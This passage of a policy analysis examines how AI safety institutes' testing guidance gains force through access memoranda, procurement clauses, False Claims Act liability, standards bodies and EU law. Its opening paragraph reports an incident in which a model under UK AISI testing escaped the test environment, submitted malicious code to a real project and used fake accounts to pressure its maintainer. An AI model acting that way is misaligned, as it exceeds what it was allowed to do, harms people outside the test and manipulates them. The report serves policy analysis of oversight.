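The right to publish matters because an institute that cannot stop a release may still be able to warn people about it. No public document sets out whether a developer can veto a report or only check it for trade secrets. UK AISI has published findings unfavorable to a developer. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute published an incident report, and then *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's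 incident* (2026), an analysis of why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic also did its own analysis.

This is good evidence that UK AISI can publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs, but weaker evidence that it has a right to, since Anthropic may have agreed to the publication. The institute also had to explain its own role, because its test environment had let the model reach people outside the test. The episode shows why a developer might want strict security terms before it hands over a model without safeguards.

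The developer decides how to respond to a bad result, and NIST describes the agreements as a way of driving "voluntary product improvements". In September 2025, NIST reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of research by CAISI and UK AISI, and both companies published accounts of the changes. Companies already want to fix security flaws, however, and the institutes have much less influence if the remedy is to postpone a profitable model. A company that publicly promised to wait for government tests and then didn't might face a claim that it misled people, under laws discussed in a later section.

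Access agreements are easy to leave, at least in Britain. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind runs for 36 months but sets no notice period or penalty for stopping early. Its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date. CAISI's terms on withdrawal are unknown.

The British and Australian governments also gave up the option of using government contracts to reward companies for staying in the agreements. Under DSIT's text, taking part neither helps nor harms Google DeepMind when it later competes for government contracts. The Australian memorandum rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulatory decisions. These clauses protect fair competition, but they leave goodwill, useful feedback and reputation as the main reasons to cooperate.

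### The dispute over British access in 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, although American testers had received it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) notes that UK AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week. The two companies had almost identical memoranda, and neither broke its memorandum.

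On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had launched all three on 22 September, so any UK AISI tests after that date would come too late to affect the release.

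A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". That aim is reasonable if a model can find unknown flaws in software that the US government uses. The policy is also consistent with the British test of Astra if US agencies had finished with that model first, which nobody has confirmed.

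The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position that month. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relies on the Telegraph, and neither the administration nor the two companies had replied to Reuters when it was published.

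The accounts also differ on what the White House did. Butcher writes that it "ordered" companies to stop sharing models and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Reuters and Politico describe a request, and no written order has appeared. Anthropic had held the model back three weeks before the request became public, but the official's remark about a general policy suggests there may have been an earlier request.

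The British government had no legal remedy for any of this. The published memoranda did not commit Anthropic and OpenAI to giving it models, and the companies could have withdrawn such a commitment anyway. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain of September 2025, the two governments undertook to advance the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI and to improve their understanding of the most advanced models. A US request to test a model first does not clearly breach such broad terms.

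A binding contract would have given Britain only limited protection. A government request is not a law, so it would not normally excuse a company from its contracts, and the companies could have told the White House that they had no choice. An export ban would be different, because English courts generally do not enforce a promise that is illegal to perform in the country where it must be performed. The US had imposed such a restriction in June 2026, when it temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so both companies had reason to think the administration could turn a request into an order.

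UK AISI's access thus depended on the US government's consent as well as the developers', although it is the developers, not the US government, that are parties to the British memoranda. A better-drafted memorandum probably would not have changed that. Britain could pass a law to fine developers that refuse access, as the EU can under its AI Act, but a developer might then have to choose between breaking British law and defying the US government.

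When access depends on consent, the parties can at least restore it quickly. If the Telegraph is right, British access came back within about three weeks of the first reports of the request, without a lawsuit. UK AISI's results of 1 December support that account for OpenAI. They cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released only in mid-November, and the institute would almost certainly have needed the company's help to test it with safeguards disabled. The institute did not say whether it had received the model before release.

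## Procurement rules that turn guidance into contract terms

Governments also buy AI, and a buyer can insist on terms that NIST has no power to impose. An agency can refuse to buy a model unless the supplier agrees to test it in a particular way. The supplier's duty then comes from the contract it signed. Getting from a guide to an enforceable promise usually takes five steps:

1. An institute publishes a guide.
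2. A central purchasing office names the guide in a policy that other agencies must follow.
3. An agency repeats the requirement in a solicitation, the document in which it invites bids.
4. A supplier wins the contract and accepts a clause containing the requirement.
5. The supplier falsely assures the agency that it complies, and the government or a whistleblower sues.

In the United States, AI evaluation guidance seems to have stopped at the first of the five steps, whereas an older NIST guide on computer security has gone through all of them.

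### How a security guide came to bind defence contractors

NIST SP 800-171 describes how companies should protect controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret material such as the drawings for an aircraft part. NIST first published it in 2015. Revision 2, which defence contractors now follow, has 110 requirements on matters such as who may log in and what to encrypt.

The Department of Defense made these requirements binding through a clause in its purchasing regulations, DFARS 252.204-7012. An early version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), listed minimum controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue mainly for federal agencies' own systems. In 2015 the department replaced the list with a reference to SP 800-171. It refined the clause in a rule published in the Federal Register (2016), which also covered requests to vary from the guide. A contractor needs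 the agreement of the department's chief information officer to skip a requirement or meet it another way. AI 800-1 also allows substitutes but doesn't require anyone to approve them.

Under a companion provision in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, a company "represents that it will implement" the SP 800-171 requirements simply by submitting an offer. The winner must then pass clause 7012 down to subcontractors whose work involves the protected information, as the defence industry group ND-ISAC explains in *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

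The clause originally required contractors to follow whichever revision of SP 800-171 was current when the agency issued its solicitation. In May 2024, as NIST was publishing Revision 3, the department fixed the requirement at Revision 2, so contractors still work to a text from 2020. It did this through a class deviation, an authorised departure from the regulations for a whole category of contracts. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (DFARS 252.204-7012)* describes the change.

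Checking compliance has been the hard part. Since late 2020, many contractors have had to score themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most unmet requirements, down to a minimum of −203. It then files the score with the department.

The department planned to add outside checks through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it introduced in 2019. After several delays and revisions, CMMC became a contract requirement on 10 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon to Officially Implement CMMC 2.0 Requirements in Contracts by Nov. 10*. Phase I relied mainly on self-assessment. In Phase II, due a year later, many contractors would have needed a certificate from an approved outside assessor.

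The Department of War suspended Phase II on 13 July 2026, before it started, arguing in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. It also told its contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from solicitations and current contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still follow clause 7012 and Revision 2 and report cyber incidents, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026). For now, the department checks compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government inspections.

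### What a false assurance costs

A contractor that misstates how secure its systems are can be sued under the False Claims Act. The act covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money, or a false statement material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company that never checked its own figures may be liable.

The government can recover treble damages (three times its loss) plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619, at the rates set in 2025, for each false claim. Suppose an agency pays $2 million for a chatbot whose supplier falsely said it had run the safety tests in the contract. If the untested product was worth $500,000 less, treble damages come to $1.5 million. Twenty invoices, each counted as a false claim, would add between about $286,000 and $572,000, so the supplier could owe roughly the $2 million it was paid.

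Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This matters for testing because a company's own engineers are the people most likely to know if it invented its test results.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million in a case that began with a whistleblower. In January 2021 the company had reported a score of 104 for its compliance with SP 800-171. An outside consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but it did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

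Georgia Tech Research Corporation, which handles research contracts for the university, paid $875,000 in September 2025 to settle government allegations. One was that the university had submitted a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not correspond to any system used for the defence work. The settlement did not decide whether that was true. An AI supplier could face similar allegations if it quoted the safety results of one version of a model and delivered another.

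The false statement must also have mattered to the buyer. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement a condition of payment is evidence of this but does not prove it. If officials kept paying a supplier they knew was breaking a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement did not matter to them. An agency that copies AI 800-2 into its contracts but never reads the reports would weaken its case that the requirement mattered.

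The wording of the AI guides is a further obstacle. SP 800-171 gives instructions, such as limiting system access to authorised users, and an assessor can usually check whether a company has followed them. Where an AI guide only asks a supplier to consider something, such as reporting item-level results, it would be very hard to prove that the supplier lied about having considered it. A claim to have run each task five times is much easier to check, and a false one could be actionable even if the contract named no guide.

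### The NIST standards that bind agencies

Under section 11331 of Title 40 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce can make security standards, called Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), compulsory for federal agencies. This power does not cover national security systems. Agencies cannot waive the standards, but the president can disapprove or change them.

FIPS bind agencies, but they also affect suppliers. FIPS 140-3, for example, sets requirements for encryption products. Companies may sell products that haven't been tested against it, but federal agencies may not rely on those products to protect sensitive information.

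A standard can also make ordinary guidance binding. FIPS 200 requires agencies to choose their security controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue that would otherwise be only advice. The Secretary could perhaps require agencies to follow AI 800-2 in the same way when they test AI systems. The statute allows compulsory standards where they are needed to improve the efficiency or security of federal systems, and a rule on testing could plausibly do either. The Commerce Department does not appear to have proposed one, and such a standard would leave developers free to test their models however they liked when selling to anyone else.

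### How far the AI guides have got

The main AI purchasing rules describe a good deal of testing, but only the Japanese guideline appears to refer to an AI safety institute's guide on how to do it.

| Rule | What it provides for | Treatment of the institutes' guides |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies test high-impact AI before using it | Describes similar testing, names no guide |
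| US memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) | Agencies test products before buying and keep a right to test them afterwards | Describes similar testing, names no guide |
| US memorandum M-26-04 (December 2025) | Agencies ask for model documentation and may ask for bias tests and benchmark scores | Describes similar testing, names no guide |
| US General Services Administration clause (October 2026) | Agencies may run automated tests on the supplier's model | Describes similar testing, apparently names no guide |
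| California executive order (March 2026) | Suppliers would certify their safeguards | Appears to do neither |
| UK Procurement Policy Note 017 (February 2025) | Buyers may ask suppliers to disclose their use of AI | Appears to do neither |
| Japanese Digital Agency guideline (May 2025) | Ministries check generative AI against lists of safety and contract questions | Appears to use J-AISI's guide as a reference |

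The three memoranda come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies. They impose duties on agencies, which must then write matching terms into their contracts.

The first, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is about how agencies use AI, including high-impact AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as who receives a public benefit. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency has no access to the model, it can query the service and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must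 stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes closest to what AI 800-2 recommends. It requires agencies to test products before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must then let them evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the supplier must give them the access and time they need. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which the supplier should not be able to see.

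An agency may also leave the testing to the supplier, but it must then ask, where practicable, for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. NIST's AI 800-2 is largely a guide to producing such results, so OMB could still cite it in a revised memorandum. OMB currently comes closest to addressing the institutes' work in a paragraph that excludes the development of general testing methods from the memorandum's scope.

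OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025) implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies that buy large language models must include contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. They must ask every supplier for an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a model card or similar summary, which often includes benchmark scores. They may also ask for bias test results, the methods behind them and details of red teaming. OMB tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment. OMB says the label is meant to support termination of the contract, but after *Escobar* it would also help the government in a False Claims Act suit.

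Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memorandum lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. Naming AI 800-2 would not answer the first objection, because suppliers would still evaluate themselves. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has gone further by drafting a clause that binds suppliers directly. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given an agency the right to request documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". The framework is NIST's general guide to managing AI risk and contains no detailed test methods. Suppliers could also have answered with existing commercial documents, so the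 reference to the framework would probably not have made them run new tests.

GSA used the framework differently in its June draft. The draft defined four kinds of company in the supply chain to match the framework's roles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, trace the definitions to the framework's first appendix. NIST's text would have helped decide which company owed which duty, but not how anyone should test a model.

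GSA removed those four definitions from the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, mentions one NIST publication, the security catalogue SP 800-53, which GSA uses to define open-source components. Neither that article nor Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports any reference to a CAISI guide.

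GSA kept the government's right to run automated assessments of a supplier's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor the government chooses. Officials could use AI 800-2 as a guide for these assessments. The supplier would not have to follow the guide, but it could lose business because of a test based on it. An agency can suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem.

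Suppliers must also tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause, and within seven days about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. If the government ends the contract because of a breach, the supplier may have to pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order's value.

GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, the same device the Pentagon used to freeze SP 800-171. It can therefore withdraw the clause without a formal rulemaking, although it plans to hold one. GSA scheduled the clause for its main government-wide contracts, known as schedules, in November 2026, so disputes have had little time to arise. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

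A rule for nearly all federal agencies would have to come from the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports calls for the council to act, but its main example is that no rule covers how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

### California, Britain and Japan

In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's procurement and technology departments to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Suppliers would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The request for recommendations does not itself change any contract, but once a supplier signed a certification, the state could enforce it under California's own false claims statute, which also allows treble damages. The state would then need to define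 an adequate safeguard, and a testing guide could help it do so.

The British government sets purchasing policy for central departments through Procurement Policy Notes. Note 017 suggests questions asking bidders to disclose whether they used AI to write their bid and whether they will use it to deliver the service. The questions do not require a supplier to evaluate a model. Other notes do impose requirements on suppliers. Under one of them, departments awarding certain contracts must require suppliers to hold a certificate from Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security scheme, or show equivalent protection. The Cabinet Office could use a similar note to bring UK AISI's testing advice into contracts. English law has no equivalent of treble damages for false claims, so a department misled about a supplier's tests would normally have to claim for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

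Japan has probably come closest to turning an institute's evaluation guidance into contract terms. In May 2025, its Digital Agency, which oversees government computing, issued a guideline on buying and using generative AI. Each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and its staff use one checklist when planning a purchase and another when drawing up the contract. The guideline appears to draw on J-AISI's guide to evaluation perspectives, and both cover risks such as harmful output, misinformation and security.

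J-AISI's guide does not yet bind suppliers the way SP 800-171 does. The procurement guideline is an internal government rule, separate from Japan's general AI statute, that directs the officials who buy AI. A supplier is bound only by what the ministry puts into the specification and the contract. If an official uses J-AISI's guide to think of questions but leaves it out of the contract, the supplier has no duty to follow it.

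### Where contract terms fall short

Contract terms bind only those who sign them, so a developer that does not sell to the government can ignore them. So can one that the government refuses to buy from, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Agencies also buy many models through resellers and software companies, and OMB concedes that what agencies can learn about those models depends "on the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". GSA's clause deals with part of this problem by making suppliers pass terms on to subcontractors, but only to subcontractors that handle government data.

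Buyers also care about different risks from those in AI 800-1. An agency buying a chatbot to answer pension questions has good reason to test its accuracy, but little reason to pay for a study of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The agencies most interested in dangerous capabilities are in defence and intelligence, but OMB's testing requirements do not apply to national security systems.

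Procurement rules often exempt ordinary commercial products. Clause 7012 does not apply to contracts solely for off-the-shelf items. OMB's acquisition memorandum excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. GSA included a similar exemption in its June draft but narrowed it in October, and the final clause expressly covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. This change is sensible because many officials will encounter AI mainly through such tools.

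An agency also needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one. MORSECORP's score on a list of fairly concrete security measures was wrong by 246 points, and the error stayed on file for more than two years. A benchmark score is harder to check, because a buyer has to ask how many times the supplier ran each task, who graded the answers and whether the model had seen the questions before. Outside assessors could do this checking, but they charge for it, and the Pentagon suspended its plan for them less than four months before it was due to begin.

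## Technical standards that take up the guidance

Contract terms bind only a government's suppliers, but a regulator can apply a technical standard to everyone who sells a product. Most standards bodies are private, and their standards are voluntary until a government refers to them. US, EU and world trade law all encourage governments to do so. This route has had little effect on the AI safety institutes' guidance so far, because no published standard appears to cite any of their evaluation guides.

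### NIST's zero draft on testing

NIST began its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed up the writing of AI standards. A zero draft is a detailed proposal that NIST writes with public input and then submits to a standards body, so that the committee has a full text to work from. NIST chose public documentation of models and datasets as one pilot topic and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) as the other.

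NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline of the TEVV standard, proposes separate meanings for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which people often use loosely. Evaluation is the general term for finding out, by a documented method, how far a system meets stated criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation and follows a repeatable procedure, such as counting how many questions in a fixed set a model answers correctly. Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot could pass verification because it replies within two seconds, as its specification requires, but fail validation because customers can't understand the replies.

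Comments on the TEVV outline closed in September 2025. Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, wrote in a 2026 slide deck, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, that staff were still turning the outlines into concrete text. When NIST updated the project's web page on 30 July 2026, it had published a full draft on documentation but only an outline on TEVV. It does not appear to have submitted either document to a standards body since.

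Even a finished TEVV standard would leave out most of what AI 800-2 recommends. NIST plans a general framework to help organisations choose their objectives and methods. Most of the methods would go in an appendix because "the field is developing too rapidly" to standardise them. AI 800-2's recommendation to report item-level results would therefore probably not become a requirement. The outline is closer to AI 800-2 on uncertainty, since NIST wants people who receive test results to understand that many findings are only probabilistic. A committee could develop that into a duty to report a margin of error, which the outline does not contain.

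NIST is also working on a separate testing framework, AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit a particular system. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. The framework is guidance, like AI 800-2, and NIST has not presented it as a future standard.

### Committees and votes

NIST plans to submit the TEVV draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). INCITS/AI would then have to propose the project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor".

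The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, which vote on whether to start a project. A working group of experts then writes the text, and the members comment and vote on later drafts. A full international standard needs the approval of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. The process usually takes about three years. If a subject is still developing, the committee can instead publish a technical specification, which goes through fewer stages.

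The committee can weaken a recommendation at any of these stages. Suppose a working draft says evaluators "shall" report item-level results. Companies that keep their test questions private might object, and the committee might settle on "should". Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a company could ignore the revised sentence and still truthfully claim to follow the standard.

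SC 42 already has its own series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and the parts closest to the institutes' work are unfinished.

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final draft, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered as a project, April 2025 |
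| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of generative AI systems that produce text | Working group has prepared a draft |
| NIST's TEVV zero draft | General framework for evaluation | Outline, not yet submitted |

Part 2 (ISO, 2025) applies an older series on software testing to AI and explains how to choose techniques according to risk. The final draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2026) covers evaluation, formal methods and simulation. ISO intends Part 7 to explain how to plan and run a red-teaming exercise, much as J-AISI's guide already does. It intends Part 8 to cover red teaming of generative AI, along with how to interpret and document the results.

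Singapore proposed Part 8, and SC 42 discussed it at a meeting in Singapore in April 2026. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that two government agencies organised the meeting. A government can therefore take testing methods to ISO through its national delegation without waiting for NIST. Britain or Japan could do the same with their institutes' guidance.

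Part 2 cannot cite AI 800-2, because ISO published Part 2 two months before NIST released the January draft. J-AISI's guides were available by then, but ISO's public summary of Part 2 mentions only the software testing series. The TEVV standard is also unlikely to cite such guidance, because NIST limits the standard's normative references (the outside documents that a user must follow to comply) to existing ISO documents. A committee that liked a recommendation in AI 800-2 would probably rewrite it as part of the standard, and readers might never learn where it came from.

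### Incorporation by reference in the United States

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act, which took effect in 1996, requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses a government standard must explain its reasons to OMB. OMB's Circular A-119 describes a consensus body as one that is open, balances different interests, follows due process and hears appeals. NIST alone decides what goes into AI 800-2, so the statutory preference does not cover the guide, though it would cover any of the guide's recommendations that SC 42 adopted.

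The statute gives agencies no new power over companies, but an agency that already regulates a product can name a standard in a regulation, with approval from the Office of the Federal Register. Violating the standard then violates the regulation, and the agency can seek the penalties its own statute provides. For example, the Consumer Product Safety Commission's rule on full-size baby cribs mainly requires compliance with ASTM F1169, a standard from a private body.

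The Food and Drug Administration could use the same method for AI in medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration could use it for AI in cars. No federal agency appears to have done this with the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Congress has not given any agency the power to write such a rule for frontier models in general, so a finished TEVV standard would remain voluntary for their developers.

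### The European presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

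The citation creates a presumption of conformity under Article 40. In its request to the two organisations, the European Commission notes that the presumption extends only to the requirements that a standard covers. For example, if a cited standard explained how to test a recruitment system for accuracy, a provider that followed it could expect regulators to accept that the system met the Act's accuracy requirement unless they had evidence to the contrary.

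National authorities can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the requirement underlying a harmonised standard, but not for ignoring the standard itself. Standards have a more direct effect on some biometric systems, which a provider may assess itself only if it fully applies the relevant standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to do so.

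The Commission requested the standards in 2023. They were due by August 2025, but CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the standards would not be ready until 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay to limited resources, an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that no existing international standard addressed. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the organisations set up a small group in October 2025 to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

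One standard, EN 18286, has completed the route. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes a public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, in which national bodies could vote and comment. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to CEN's catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026), and the standard came out in July. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

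EN 18286, however, covers how a company organises its work, not how to test a model. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle among the standard's subjects. The standard is meant to support compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems would be more relevant to the institutes' work, but it reached public enquiry only in May 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives a publication date of January 2027.

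The delays have also changed the law. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, whose preamble refers to the "delayed preparation of standards". The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Until those duties apply, a provider has little legal use for the presumption.

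Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the kind the institutes mostly test. But the Commission's request for standards focuses on high-risk systems, and an EU code of practice covers general-purpose models until standards exist.

NIST's work could in principle reach EU law through ISO. CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones, and Smith notes that they are preparing to adopt ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation. If SC 42 published a TEVV standard, CEN and CENELEC could adopt it and the Commission could cite it. After NIST finished its draft, this would take several more votes in at least two organisations.

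### The trade-law rule

Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that write mandatory product rules to use a relevant international standard as a basis for them if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim such as safety. Under Article 2.5, other members must presume that a rule that follows the standard for such an aim does not restrict trade unnecessarily, although they can try to prove otherwise.

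In the leading case, Peru challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" on preserved fish for a single European species. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species, including one that Peru exports, with a qualifying label such as "Pacific sardines". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2002 that a regulation which contradicts a standard is not based on it, and that the complaining country must prove that the standard would achieve the regulator's aims.

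A country that wanted to make sellers test AI in cars or medical devices might therefore have to start from the ISO/IEC 42119 series, even if its own institute recommended something else. But the agreement covers goods, and a chatbot used through a website looks more like a service, which other WTO rules govern. The EU notified its proposed AI Act to the WTO under the agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought the agreement might cover at least part of the Act.

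Only governments can bring a WTO case. If the losing government does not change its rule, the winner can eventually get permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs. This threat has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals. A government that loses can now appeal and leave the case unresolved. No member appears to have brought a dispute over an AI testing rule. A standard as general as NIST's outline would constrain governments very little, since almost any sensible testing requirement would be consistent with it.

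### Objections to using standards

Standards committees work more slowly than AI developers. NIST took 16 months from announcing the zero drafts to publishing one full draft, while developers release major models several times a year. Committees can cut stages, as CEN and CENELEC did, but the law firm CMS reports that several members of the European technical committee thought this could undermine consensus. NIST's solution is to standardise concepts, which should stay useful for longer than a particular benchmark. However, a developer can follow such a standard without testing its models much better than before.

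Another complaint is that companies help write the rules that will apply to them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that corporate interests were represented by 56% of the experts on France's national AI standards committee, 50% in Britain and 58% in the Netherlands. Euronews (2025) reported these figures and a remark by Sebastian Hallensleben, chair of the joint European committee, that standards bodies' focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

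The European Commission (2025) replied that consumer groups, trade unions and children's rights organisations were taking part much more than they do for other products. It also reviews each standard before citing it. Companies have expertise that a committee needs, and a majority of seats does not prove that they got the text they wanted. But outsiders can't easily check whether they did, because the committee does not publish its minutes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into this and the balance of interests. In a letter to the Commission, she called the issues significant because of "the status of harmonised standards as part of EU law". She cannot order the Commission to act, but on 27 November 2026 she asked it to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards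 for AI*, 2026).

Standards also cost money to read. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 42119 has 34 pages and costs 159 Swiss francs, whereas NIST's guides are free to download. A large developer can easily afford that price, but it adds up for a charity or journalist who has to consult dozens of standards to check what the law requires. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on public access to harmonised standards in March 2024, in a case brought by two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Commission had refused on copyright grounds to give them four standards, mostly on toy safety. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these four. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to publish them free of charge. In the United States,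 a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that agencies had incorporated into law, because its non-commercial copying was fair use.

The last worry is that governments will make immature test methods compulsory, and this risk is greatest with incorporation by reference. ISO reviews its technical specifications within three years, but a regulation would keep requiring the edition it names, as the Pentagon's contract clause does with SP 800-171. Article 40 carries less risk because a European provider that finds a better test can use it and justify the choice.

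## The EU code of practice

No harmonised standard yet covers general-purpose models, so the EU uses a code of practice to explain how developers should test the most advanced ones. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires testing, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that neglect it. The code mentions the AI safety institutes only once, in a passage that carries little weight. But it requires "state-of-the-art" testing, and an institute's guide could help show what that means.

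### From the Act to the code

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

*Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

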